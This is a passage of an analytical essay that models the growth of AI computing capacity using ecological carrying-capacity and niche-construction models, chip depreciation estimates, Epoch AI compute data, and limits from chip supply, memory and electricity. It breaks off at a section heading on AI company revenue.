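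Data centres don't show this pattern so far. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects scheduled for 2025 and finds that the median build was five months shorter than in the company's older data, and that large sites took about as long as small ones. SynMax sells this kind of forecast, and its median leaves out the most extreme delays, but Colossus 2 is consistent with its findings. If the delay lengthens, chip factories and power supply are more likely causes than data centre construction.

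τ runs from the activity that pays for a project to the day its chips can be used, so none of these figures matches it exactly. Finding land and arranging power come before land clearing and make τ longer. Borrowing makes it shorter, because a lender who expects AI revenue in 2028 can pay for construction in 2026.

### Wear and the ceiling it creates

Wear enters the building equation as a loss term, in which δ is the share of capacity that operators retire each year. With the population close to its capacity, the equation becomes

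dK/dt = sK^φ − δK

Capacity stops changing when building just replaces what wears out, so that sK^φ = δK. Dividing by K^φ and solving gives

K* = (s/δ)^(1/(1 − φ))

When φ is below 1, this is a stable ceiling. Wear grows in proportion to K, but building grows more slowly, so maintaining a large enough stock takes all the builders' effort.

When φ equals 1, capacity grows at the rate s − δ, so it grows only if s is greater than δ. This means each place has to pay for more than one new place before its hardware is retired. Construction delays slow growth but don't change this condition.

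Suppose again that the example population has 1,000 places and is building 500 a year:

| φ | δ = 20% | δ = 33% | δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ceiling of 6,250 | ceiling of 2,250 | ceiling of 1,000 |
| 0.9 | ceiling of 9.5 million | ceiling of 57,700 | ceiling of 1,000 |
| 1 | grows at 0.30 per year | grows at 0.17 per year | no growth |

At φ = 0.9, raising δ from 20% to 33% lowers the ceiling by a factor of 165. But the ceiling of 9.5 million is so remote that the population is only about 56,000 after 20 years. Knowing that a ceiling exists could therefore be of no use to a forecaster for decades.

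When φ is above 1, K* is a threshold instead of a ceiling. With φ = 1.5 and δ = 20%, it is 160 places. A smaller stock wears out faster than its population can replace it, so it shrinks. A larger stock grows faster than it wears out and, if construction is instant, still reaches a singularity, after 5.1 years instead of 4.

### How long AI chips last

The public dispute about chip lifetimes is mostly about accounting. A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the server's expected useful life, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years. According to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*, Alphabet and Microsoft both assumed three years in 2020 and six by 2023. Amazon went from four years to six, then back to five in 2025. Meta moved to five and a half years in January 2025, and expected the change to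 cut its depreciation expense for the year by about $2.9 billion.

The investor Michael Burry estimates that the chips' real useful life is two to three years and that the industry will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia disputes his criticism. Jarc, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025), estimates one to two years because Nvidia now releases new chips every year. He gives little weight to the continued demand for the three-year-old H100 because, he says, a few companies use investors' money to subsidise computing for their customers.

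Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, rejects the charge that longer depreciation periods amount to fraud. Under accounting rules, each company estimates how long it expects to benefit from an asset, which can differ from the asset's physical life. Many of the extensions also date from a time when ordinary processors filled most data centres. Still, she expects companies that depreciate AI chips over six years to shorten that period, as Amazon did. Amazon attributed its change to the pace of AI development.

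A chip counts toward carrying capacity until its operator switches it off. Brightman, another critic of the accounting, argues in Fortune (2026) that a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running cost and cost of capital. That is a sensible test for buying a chip, but an owner who has already bought one will keep it running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Falling prices for old chips therefore reduce s, the money available for building, well before they raise δ. The exception is a site short of power, where an operator may remove a working chip to make room for a better one. The rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 is also evidence against the shortest estimates of chip life, at least while hardware remains scarce.

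A five-year life doesn't mean that a fifth of all chips retire every year. In a fast-growing stock most chips are young, and few are old enough to retire. If every chip lasts exactly as long as expected, the yearly retirement rates are:

| Chip life | Stock triples every year | Stock grows 20% a year | Stock is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14% | 41% | 50% |
| 3 years | 4% | 25% | 33% |
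| 5 years | 0.5% | 12% | 20% |

While capacity is tripling every year, extending chip life from three years to five makes little difference to the growth rate. Chip life becomes important when growth slows, because retirements then catch up with new construction. If construction stopped altogether after a long run of tripling, a stock of five-year chips would shrink only slightly at first. In the fifth year it would lose about two-thirds of its original size, as the chips built in the last year of the boom wore out.

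## How do biologists describe organisms that build or exhaust their own resources?

The logistic equation needs a value for K but doesn't explain where it comes from. Ecologists can derive K from a consumer-resource model, which tracks a population and the resource it uses as two separate quantities. For N sheep on a pasture that holds R tonnes of grass, a common version is

dR/dt = ρR(1 − R/M) − aRN

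dN/dt = N(eaR − m)

Without sheep, the grass would grow logistically towards a maximum of M tonnes, with a growth rate of ρ while it is sparse. Each sheep eats aR tonnes a year, so it eats more when grass is plentiful. Each tonne eaten produces e lambs, and sheep die at the rate m.

### Deriving K from grass and sheep

Suppose grass regrows much faster than sheep breed. The amount of grass then settles almost at once at the level where regrowth matches grazing, and the logistic equation follows in three steps:

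1. Setting dR/dt to zero gives the grass left standing: R = M(1 − aN/ρ).
2. Putting this into the equation for sheep gives dN/dt = N[(eaM − m) − (ea²M/ρ)N].
3. This is a logistic equation with r = eaM − m and K = (ρ/a)(1 − m/(eaM)).

K therefore depends on how fast the grass grows, how hard the sheep graze and how quickly they die. The growth rate r depends on some of the same quantities, so r and K are not independent, although the logistic equation has a separate parameter for each.

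With M = 1,000 tonnes, ρ = 20, a = 0.01, e = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the pasture reproduces the earlier example, in which r was 0.5 and K was 1,000:

| Change | r | K | Grass left at K (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Regrowth rate ρ doubles | 0.5 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Maximum grass M doubles | 1.5 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Death rate m halves | 0.75 | 1,500 | 250 |
| Grazing rate a doubles | 1.5 | 750 | 250 |

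Faster regrowth raises K in proportion. Each further increase in M raises K by less, and can never lift it above ρ/a, which is 2,000 sheep. Neither change leaves more grass standing in the end, because the flock grows until it eats all the extra grass. Better grazers lower K in this example because they crop the pasture below half its maximum, where total regrowth is slower.

If the grass responds slowly, the first step fails and the flock can overshoot. Sheep born in a good year go on eating after the grass has thinned, numbers fall, and the pasture recovers. Let s be the share of M left standing at K. The flock approaches K without swinging around it only if

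ρ > 4m(1 − s)/s²

In the original example this requires ρ to be above 4, and it is 20. With M five times as large, ρ would have to be above 180. K would then be 1,800, but after any disturbance the flock's size would swing around that number about every 2.2 years, with each swing roughly a ninth the size of the last.

The swings in this model always die away, but they can become permanent if the model limits how much each sheep can eat. Ecologists call the destabilising effect of a richer pasture the paradox of enrichment. Brown, Ferris and colleagues point out in *Modeling Direct Positive Feedback Between Predators and Prey* that this prediction may change when consumers also help their food supply, for example by returning nutrients to the soil.

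### Organisms that make their own habitat

Beavers dam streams, and the ponds let them travel further by water, where they are safer than on land. In 1994 the ecologists Clive Jones, John Lawton and Moshe Shachak named such activity ecosystem engineering. The term covers organisms that create, destroy or modify habitats, or change the resources available to other species.

John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed the broader idea of niche construction from work by Richard Lewontin in the 1980s. *Niche Construction Theory* (Odling-Smee, Erwin and colleagues, 2013) defines it as organisms modifying their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. The effects can be good or bad for the organism that causes them. The paper separates the change in the environment, which it equates with ecosystem engineering, from the evolution that may follow.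 A model of population size needs only the environmental change. The paper also uses the term "ecological inheritance" for altered conditions that pass to later generations, including to unrelated organisms.

Gurney and Lawton, in *The population dynamics of ecosystem engineers*, built such a model in 1996. Land in it is virgin, usable or degraded. Engineers turn virgin land into usable land, usable land decays, and degraded land slowly becomes virgin again. Gonzalez, Lambert and Ricciardi (2008), in *When does ecosystem engineering cause invasion and species replacement?*, give a simple version. In the notation used here, with V for virgin land and K for usable land, it reads:

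dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

dK/dt = bNV − δK

dV/dt = ρ(T − V − K) − bNV

T is the total amount of land, measured by the number of engineers it could hold. Each engineer converts a share b of the virgin land into usable land per year. Usable land decays at the rate δ, and ρ is now the rate at which degraded land recovers.

At equilibrium N equals K, so building balances decay when bV = δ. This leaves δ/b places of virgin land, and the rest follows from the third equation:

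K = (T − δ/b)/(1 + δ/ρ)

The population can survive only if b is greater than δ/T. While nearly all the land is virgin, each engineer builds bT places a year, so the condition means that an engineer must build more than one place in the time one place lasts. This is the same condition as s > δ in the earlier building equation with φ = 1. As virgin land runs short, each engineer builds less.

Take 10,000 places of land, b = 0.0002 and δ = 20% a year. Virgin land always settles at 1,000 places, but the population depends heavily on recovery:

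| Average recovery time | Engineers at equilibrium | Degraded places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| 5 years | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 20 years | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| 50 years | 818 | 8,182 |

In the last row, doubling the engineers' building skill would add only about 45 members. Halving the recovery time would add nearly 700.

Slow recovery also produces a boom. If a small founding population fills new places quickly and the land never recovers, usable land peaks at

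T − (δ/b)[1 + ln(bT/δ)]

which is about 6,700 places here. With a 50-year recovery the first peak is about the same, eight times what the land can support in the long run. An observer who saw only the boom would find a feedback that worked very well.

*Influence of technological progress and renewability on the sustainability of ecosystem engineers* (Lopes and Fontanari, 2018) applies a version with separate generations to human societies. When land recovered slowly, the population went through repeated cycles of prosperity and collapse, sometimes falling to around a ten-billionth of the total habitat. The population always recovers in the equations, but a real population of a few million would be extinct, because it can't shrink to a fraction of one member.

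If land never recovers, the engineers in Lopes and Fontanari's model survive long after the last virgin land is gone by living on what earlier generations built. Lopes and Fontanari compare this to wealth. They also find that more efficient engineers can avoid the cycles, which supports the optimistic view of technology. But they acknowledge leaving out the Jevons effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource. That effect is one of the main reasons to doubt the optimistic view.

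Gonzalez and colleagues also studied engineers that build more effectively together, so that total building rises with the square of their number. This corresponds to φ = 2 while virgin land is plentiful, and creates a minimum viable population. In one set of simulations, a starting population of 1 died out, one of 2 grew after a long delay, and one of 4 grew quickly. With ten times as much usable land at the start, a population of 0.01 was enough. A colony that dies out can therefore help the next one by leaving usable land behind.

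### Who benefits from building?

Building takes effort, and neighbours who don't build may still use the result. In 2009 David Krakauer, Karen Page and Douglas Erwin modelled organisms that divide their effort between reproducing and maintaining a shared niche that raises the carrying capacity, K. Wetherington and Keymer (2020) summarise the results in *Expansion, Exploitation and Extinction*: a population living alone does best with a roughly even split, but in competition the type that invests least in the niche drives out the builders and then loses the niche they had maintained.

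*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* models an extreme case. Some microbes in a culture vessel, called cooperators, make an enzyme that turns a nutrient into usable food. Without cheaters, which eat the food but don't make the enzyme, cooperators can survive indefinitely. Once even a few cheaters appear, the ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls until there is too little enzyme, and both die out.

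Builders do better if they can keep some of the benefit. Gerlee and Anderson (2014), in *The evolution of carrying capacity in constrained and expanding tumour cell populations*, studied this in cancer cells, some of which can make their surroundings support more cells. The capacity that cell type i experiences is

Kᵢ = γkᵢ + (1 − γ)k̄

where kᵢ is the capacity its own efforts would provide, k̄ is the average over all cells present, and γ is the private share. Suppose a rare new type would double capacity and is otherwise identical to its neighbours. With Gerlee and Anderson's birth and death rates, its initial growth rate in a well-mixed population would be:

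| Private share γ | Growth of the new type per generation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 45% |

A small private share of the benefit is therefore enough to favour building. In simulations of 1,000 generations, average capacity rose nearly sixty-fold when the benefit was wholly private and changed little when cells shared most of it.

Organisms that build resources can keep part of the benefit for their offspring by building close by. Wetherington and Keymer simulated a grid on which builders restored destroyed patches around them, while exploiters occupied patches without restoring any. Builders had the advantage when they restored only adjacent patches, because their offspring were the closest candidates to occupy them. When builders restored patches further away, exploiters won, and in some runs the whole population then collapsed.

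For AI hardware, the private share is close to 1 because the owner of a data centre decides whose models run there and can charge for access, as xAI did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Free-riding is therefore unlikely to reduce chip purchases much. Free-riding matters more for published research and openly released models, which competitors can use without paying.

When a company buys chips with the revenue from one model, the benefit is reserved for the company but not for that model. The company can use the chips to run the model's successor, much as a later generation of beavers can inherit a pond.

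### How people raised their own carrying capacity

Humans have changed K mostly by learning. In *Homage to Malthus, Ricardo, and Boserup*, Richerson and Boyd make K in the logistic equation depend on technology and argue that, in the long run, population normally grows at the rate at which technology raises K. This is because people, like AI instances, can multiply faster than K usually rises.

Richerson and Boyd define prosperity as spare capacity per person, (K − N)/N, where K is the carrying capacity and N is the population. If K grows at a steady rate g that is below r, the population's maximum growth rate, prosperity settles at g/(r − g). With r at 3% a year, spare capacity is about 3% of the population when K grows by 0.1% a year, and 200% when K grows by 2%. If K grows faster than r, prosperity rises without limit. Richerson and Boyd think this is happening in the modern world, probably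 for the first time in history. AI instances can multiply within minutes, so their carrying capacity is very unlikely to grow faster than they can.

The economist Michael Kremer tested a stronger claim in 1993, that a larger population also makes technology advance faster. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something and everyone can use each invention, the growth rate of technology is proportional to N. With N filling K, this gives

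dN/dt = hN²

where h is a constant. This is the building equation with φ = 2, so it leads to a singularity.

Kremer compared the equation with population estimates going back a million years. For most of that time, population grew faster when it was larger. This stopped being true in the twentieth century, when birth rates fell in richer countries and people no longer responded to extra capacity by having more children.

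His second test used regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. The largest should have had the most inventors and the fastest progress. By about 1500, the Old World had roughly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out. This order fits the prediction, but the sample is only a handful of regions, and the early population figures are rough reconstructions. The Old World also had more plants and animals suited to farming.

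Kremer's result doesn't give a value of φ for computing, because an invention can help everyone at once, whereas a chip running one instance at full load can't run another. A value near 2 would require AI to speed up the discovery of better ways to build hardware, with the rate of progress proportional to the number of instances.

People can also reduce carrying capacity, K. Richerson and Boyd subtract environmental damage from K and treat non-renewable resources as a stock that can run down. Their example is nitrogen fertiliser. According to figures they cite from 1997, natural processes on land fixed 90 to 140 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, while industry fixed about 80 million, largely with fossil fuels. They worry that this has created an "overhang", a population larger than the Earth could feed without those fuels. AI capacity could also have an overhang if lenders and advertising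 profits pay for more chips than AI revenue can replace.

Stutz adds this kind of loss to the second version of Cohen's model, in which each newcomer adds less capacity than the last. The revised model subtracts a term for consumption that rises as a power of population, so c becomes negative at large populations.

The consumption term greatly changes the forecast. Stutz first fitted Cohen's original model to population data up to 2012, and one of the best fits projected 59 billion people in 2100 and 286 billion by 2500. With the consumption term, the model matched the past about equally well and also agreed with United Nations projections of slowing growth. That agreement is weak evidence for the term, because Stutz had two more parameters to adjust and tuned them partly to those projections. Still, the comparison shows that a model with eroding capacity can fit two centuries of rapid growth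 about as well as one without it.

### Does the comparison hold for computing hardware?

AI chips resemble a beaver's pond more than a sheep's grass:

| | Grass | Beaver pond | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of use | Sheep eat it | Beavers occupy it | Instances occupy them |
| Main loss | Grazing | Decay | Wear and retirement |
| Renewal | Regrows by itself | Beavers build | Companies build |
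| Access | Any sheep in the field | Mostly nearby animals | Whoever the owner admits |

When an AI instance stops running, the next one can use the same chip. Running more instances today therefore lowers the future carrying capacity, K, only slightly, through wear on the chips. This removes the kind of overshoot in the pasture model, where too many sheep eat the grass that future sheep need.

*Ecosystem engineering of public and private goods* (Wilson and Cuddington, 2007) distinguishes changes that nobody uses up, such as a warmer environment, from resources that members of the population consume. In its model, feedback from the environment could lead to runaway growth or two possible stable states, and consumable resources could also produce oscillations. Chips fall between the two groups, because an AI instance keeps others from using a chip only while it runs.

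The boom in the engineer model has a closer counterpart in data centre construction, which needs sites with electricity. Suitable sites are limited, as virgin land is. But a site with worn-out chips still has its building and power connection, so its owner can install new chips within months. That puts computing nearer the top of the recovery table than the bottom. A slowdown as unused sites run out therefore seems more likely than a collapse caused by exhausted sites. Companies could still build too much because they misjudged demand, but none of these ecological models describes that.

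The most serious objection to the comparison is that AI instances don't build anything in these examples. People decide to buy the chips and build the data centres. By Odling-Smee and colleagues' definition, the companies are the niche constructors, and AI is the species whose niche they enlarge.

Gerlee and Anderson describe an ant, *Myrmelachista schumanni*, that nests in the tree *Duroia hirsuta* and kills competing plants with formic acid. More *Duroia* trees then grow, which gives the ants more places to nest. The tree becomes more common because it is useful to the ants that clear away its competitors.

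Crops and livestock are the closest comparison to AI. A wild grass from the Middle East became wheat, which now covers more than 200 million hectares, and more than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time. Farmers cleared the fields and built the barns because selling the crops and animals covered the expense, and income from one year's herd could buy land for a larger one. A model that left out this feedback because people did the building would have badly underestimated the number of chickens.

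The building equation applies whoever does the building, but when people do it, their decisions affect the constant s. Suppose a place for one cow costs $1,000, and each cow earns a profit of $200 a year, half of which the farmer spends on new places. Each cow then adds 0.1 places a year, so s is 0.1, and the herd's profits can pay for its growth only if a place lasts more than ten years. If the price of milk falls and the profit halves, s halves too, even though the cows are the same. A beaver's building rate depends mostly on biology and terrain, so a price change can't alter it overnight.

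The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, as cars and tractors came to do the same work for less money. Farmers had set aside large areas of land to feed the animals. That land could still have fed many more than remained in 1960, but owners had stopped paying for them.

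## How fast is computing capacity growing, and what limits it?

Buyers of AI hardware are still adding capacity at a rising rate, unlike the owners of horses and mules. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

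These figures describe additions to capacity, but K depends on installed compute, which is the sum of past additions minus retired chips. Additions and installed compute can grow at different rates for years, and it is often unclear which one a published growth rate describes.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number mainly from revenue. It works out how much a company earned from each type of chip, divides that by the chip's price, and multiplies the result by the chip's computing power relative to an H100. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips (90% interval: 461,000 to 638,000) at roughly $43,000 each in the third quarter of 2025. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so these chips added 1.37 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has less evidence for its estimates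 for Amazon and Huawei, and it warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei too literally.

The growth rates are more reliable than the totals. If Epoch AI assumed prices that were 20% too low in every year, it would overstate each year's sales by the same proportion, and the growth rate would be unaffected. A wrong price for one new generation of chips would distort the growth rate, because a new generation can take over most of Nvidia's sales within about a year.

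In January 2026 Epoch AI published a higher growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Its headline referred to total available computing capacity, but Epoch AI had fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so this is also a growth rate for additions. The main difference from the October figure is the period: the January trend includes the surge of 2023, and the October one starts after it. Adding up the quarterly sales in the January data shows the change:

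| Third quarter of | All makers covered (H100-equivalents) | Growth in a year | Nvidia only (H100-equivalents) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | – | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3-fold | 343,000 | 4.6-fold |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5-fold | 832,000 | 2.4-fold |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9-fold | 2.37 million | 2.9-fold |

Part of the apparent steady decline in the first growth column comes from how Epoch AI collected the data. Its figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, which exaggerates that year's growth. Growth in Nvidia's sales, which the data cover throughout, slowed sharply after 2023 and then sped up a little.

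Epoch AI sees some evidence that additions have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had recently started shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of July 2026.

Nvidia's revenue shows no sign of a slowdown either. Chen (2026), in *Chart*, reports that its year-on-year growth had accelerated for four quarters in a row. Sales to the largest cloud companies doubled, and sales to its other data-centre customers grew even faster. Higher chip prices can also raise revenue, so this is only indirect evidence about computing power.

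Growth in a single quarter can be misleading. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. If that pace lasted a year, shipments would grow 16-fold. But compared with the January data's figure for the third quarter of 2025, they had grown about 2.5-fold, the same as the industry trend.

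### From additions to installed compute

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while additions grew 2.7-fold. The stock grew faster because it was still small compared with what the industry was adding. This effect fades as the stock gets larger. The next table starts from cumulative sales of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and assumes that yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold and that no chips retire:

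| Year | Added during the year (millions) | Stock at the end (millions) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5-fold |

The growth rate of K therefore falls for three years even though chip production never slows. An analyst who expected an S-curve could easily mistake this for the start of a plateau.

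A real slowdown in chip sales would take time to show up in the stock. If sales stayed at their 2025 level, the stock would still grow by two thirds in 2026 and by 40% in 2027. On an S-curve, additions peak at the inflection point, so an inflection in K would show up in quarterly sales much sooner than in the total. Sales are still doubling every nine months, which suggests that K has not reached an inflection point, but we can't tell from this how far away one might be.

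These numbers are not enough to estimate the returns exponent φ. In the building equation, additions rise in proportion to K^φ, which would make φ equal to ln 2.7/ln 3, or about 0.9. But any stock that grows at a steady percentage rate gives a value close to 1, even if advertising profits paid for every chip.

### Why capacity for agents grows faster than chip capacity

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) gives yearly growth of 4.6-fold for agent capacity and 2.6-fold for raw compute. These figures imply that each unit of raw compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

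The gap arises because running an agent requires reading from memory as well as arithmetic. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights and the stored context of each session, which is the text the next token depends on. The chips can read the weights once for many sessions, but they have to read each session's context separately.

In its article on a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI calculates how much data must be read from memory to run the model Kimi K2.6. The weights take up about 500 gigabytes. A session with 8,000 tokens of context needs about 0.28 gigabytes more, so around 1,800 such sessions add as much reading as the weights. An agent working on a large software project may have 128,000 tokens of context, in which case about 110 sessions are enough. The arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data, so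 faster memory lets the same chip serve more agents.

H100-equivalents compare chips only by their arithmetic, leaving out memory and communication between chips. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market with reduced computing power, counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so that figure greatly understates its usefulness for long sessions. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which corrects for such differences by including all three factors. Li combined the index with chip sales to obtain the 4.6-fold figure.

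It is uncertain how long agent capacity can keep growing faster than raw compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data, was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold. If those rates continued, memory bandwidth would eventually stop being the bottleneck, and capacity would grow only as fast as computing power. When Epoch AI estimated capacity for a fixed AI model on Nvidia's newest chips, growth was about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long sessions, with almost no gain from memory. The November index shows a much larger gain from memory, so the estimated gain depends a good deal on the method.

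With q held fixed, K grew 2.6-fold. Counting agents instead gives faster growth and a population that depends on the choice of model. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

### How one developer can outgrow the world

OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, a 4.5-fold increase. A developer's compute is its share of the world total multiplied by that total, so its growth has two parts:

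growth of the developer = growth of the world total × growth of its share

If chips enter service one quarter after their sale, the world total rose from about 5 million to 16 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 3.2-fold. OpenAI's share rose from about 8% to 11%, or 1.4-fold. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.4 gives the 4.5-fold increase in OpenAI's capacity. A forecast of K for AI as a whole based on OpenAI's growth would mistakenly include the rise in its share, which was matched by a fall in other users' combined share.

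Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 leave a lot of room for further gains:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
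| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used under 40% of the total. The rest went to smaller developers, openly released models run by other companies, and systems such as those that choose advertisements and videos. The shares would be higher if chips took longer to enter service.

AI companies' share of the world's compute cannot exceed 100%, and they could soon approach that limit. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, investment in AI hardware would then have to more than double every year.

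The slowdown would probably begin before that. Google and Meta need much of their hardware for their own products, and a developer that wants a larger share has to outbid them and everyone else. Even so, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This is faster than the growth in computing capacity added worldwide, so it partly reflects a decision to concentrate hardware in a few very large sites. A single site could at most hold all the world's chips, and it will usually run short of electricity long before that.

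According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the chip industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared, mostly for video games. Factories could switch to new designs fairly easily, so AI companies could expand by taking over existing production capacity. That allowed a burst of growth that new factories alone could not have supported. As AI takes up more of the suitable production lines, its growth depends increasingly on how fast the industry builds new ones.

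### Signs of a shortage

Nvidia said in 2026 that its supply might fall about $100 billion short of demand the following year. At Epoch AI's estimated price for a B300, that is about 2.3 million chips, or 5.9 million H100-equivalents. This is more than a quarter of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. (The conversion is rough, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment, and newer chips will have different prices and speeds.)

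The behaviour of AI companies suggests that the chip shortage is real, even though chip sellers have an interest in describing demand as enormous and customers who fear a shortage may order more than they need. Anthropic limited its customers' use at peak hours and rented a data centre from a direct competitor. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, yet it rents capacity from SpaceX. Companies with that much money would probably not do this if they could get enough chips of their own in time.

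In the short run, money mostly changes which instances run. A richer developer can outbid a poorer one for chips, and higher prices can keep less valuable work from running.

### Chips, packaging and memory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. It can devote a larger share of its advanced production to them within months if AI companies pay more than makers of phones and laptops. Once those customers won't give up any more capacity, increasing output requires new factories, which take years to build. Extra spending therefore increases the supply of AI chips quickly at first, then much more slowly.

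The industry can also get more computing power from each chip. In Epoch AI's January data, Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, but the total computing power of those chips nearly tripled. Part of the increase came from the weak H20 dropping out of Nvidia's sales. Much of the rest came from larger chips. A B200 or B300 joins two big pieces of silicon where an H100 has one, so Nvidia needed more wafers to make about the same number of chips.

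After the wafer stage, manufacturers mount the processor and its memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. This step, called advanced packaging, limited the supply of AI chips in 2023, when demand jumped and few factories could do it. Packaging lines are easier to add than chip factories. TSMC said it more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025. With enough notice, manufacturers can ease this limit in a year or two by spending more.

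High-bandwidth memory looks harder to expand. It stacks memory chips on top of one another to deliver data very quickly, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates, in a post collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect higher prices, more memory per chip, or both.

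Memory makers can convert production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory fairly quickly. But Micron said in 2024 that its high-bandwidth memory used about three times as much wafer area per bit, so each bit made for AI displaces about three bits for phones and computers. Once those markets can spare no more, memory makers need new factories too.

This limit matters most for long agent sessions, which depend on memory more than on arithmetic. If memory production fell behind, capacity for agents could grow more slowly than the number of H100-equivalents, the reverse of what Li found in 2026.

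### Electricity and sites

In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that by July, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's usage.

More efficient chips slow the growth in demand for power but don't come close to stopping it. Multiplying the number of chips in Epoch AI's January data by their rated power gives about 1.1 gigawatts for those sold in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.1 gigawatts, nearly double, for those sold in the same quarter a year later. The later chips had 2.9 times as much computing power in total, so computing power per watt improved by a little over 40%.

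If additions continue to grow 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving at its present rate, the power that new chips need will grow about 1.7-fold a year. Chips sold in the third quarter of 2030 alone would need about 33 gigawatts. A year of sales at that level would require more than a quarter of the electricity the United States now uses on average, not counting cooling and other equipment. Additions could keep growing at the present rate for a few more years, but sustaining that growth into the 2030s would take either much more efficient chips or an expansion of power supply with few precedents.

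Individual sites face the problem sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. Developers can split their hardware among several sites, especially for running agents, since separate sessions need to exchange little data. Total power therefore matters more for K than the power available at any one site.

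Money speeds up some steps more than others. A developer can buy land and build on it comparatively quickly, or pay more for a site that already has a grid connection. It can also install its own gas turbines, although turbine makers have long backlogs and can't expand production quickly. New transmission lines and large power stations need permits and years of construction. In the US, the wait for a connection already averages about four years, and paying more mainly moves one customer ahead of another in the queue.

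## How much of the new capacity does AI revenue pay for?

Chips and data centres cost money long before anyone can run an AI instance on them. Some of that money comes from customers who already pay for AI. The rest comes from companies and lenders who expect customers to pay much more later. A short formula gives the growth that customers' money could support by itself. It needs four quantities:

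- p: the cost of putting one unit of compute into service, including its share of the building and power equipment
- v: the revenue that the unit earns in a year
- σ: the share of revenue that operators spend on new hardware
- δ: the depreciation rate

Each unit returns σv a year to hardware, which buys σv/p new units. Subtracting wear gives

self-financed growth = σv/p − δ

This is the building equation with φ = 1, and s is now σv/p. It works as it did for the herd of cows, except that s is based on revenue instead of profit.

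### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

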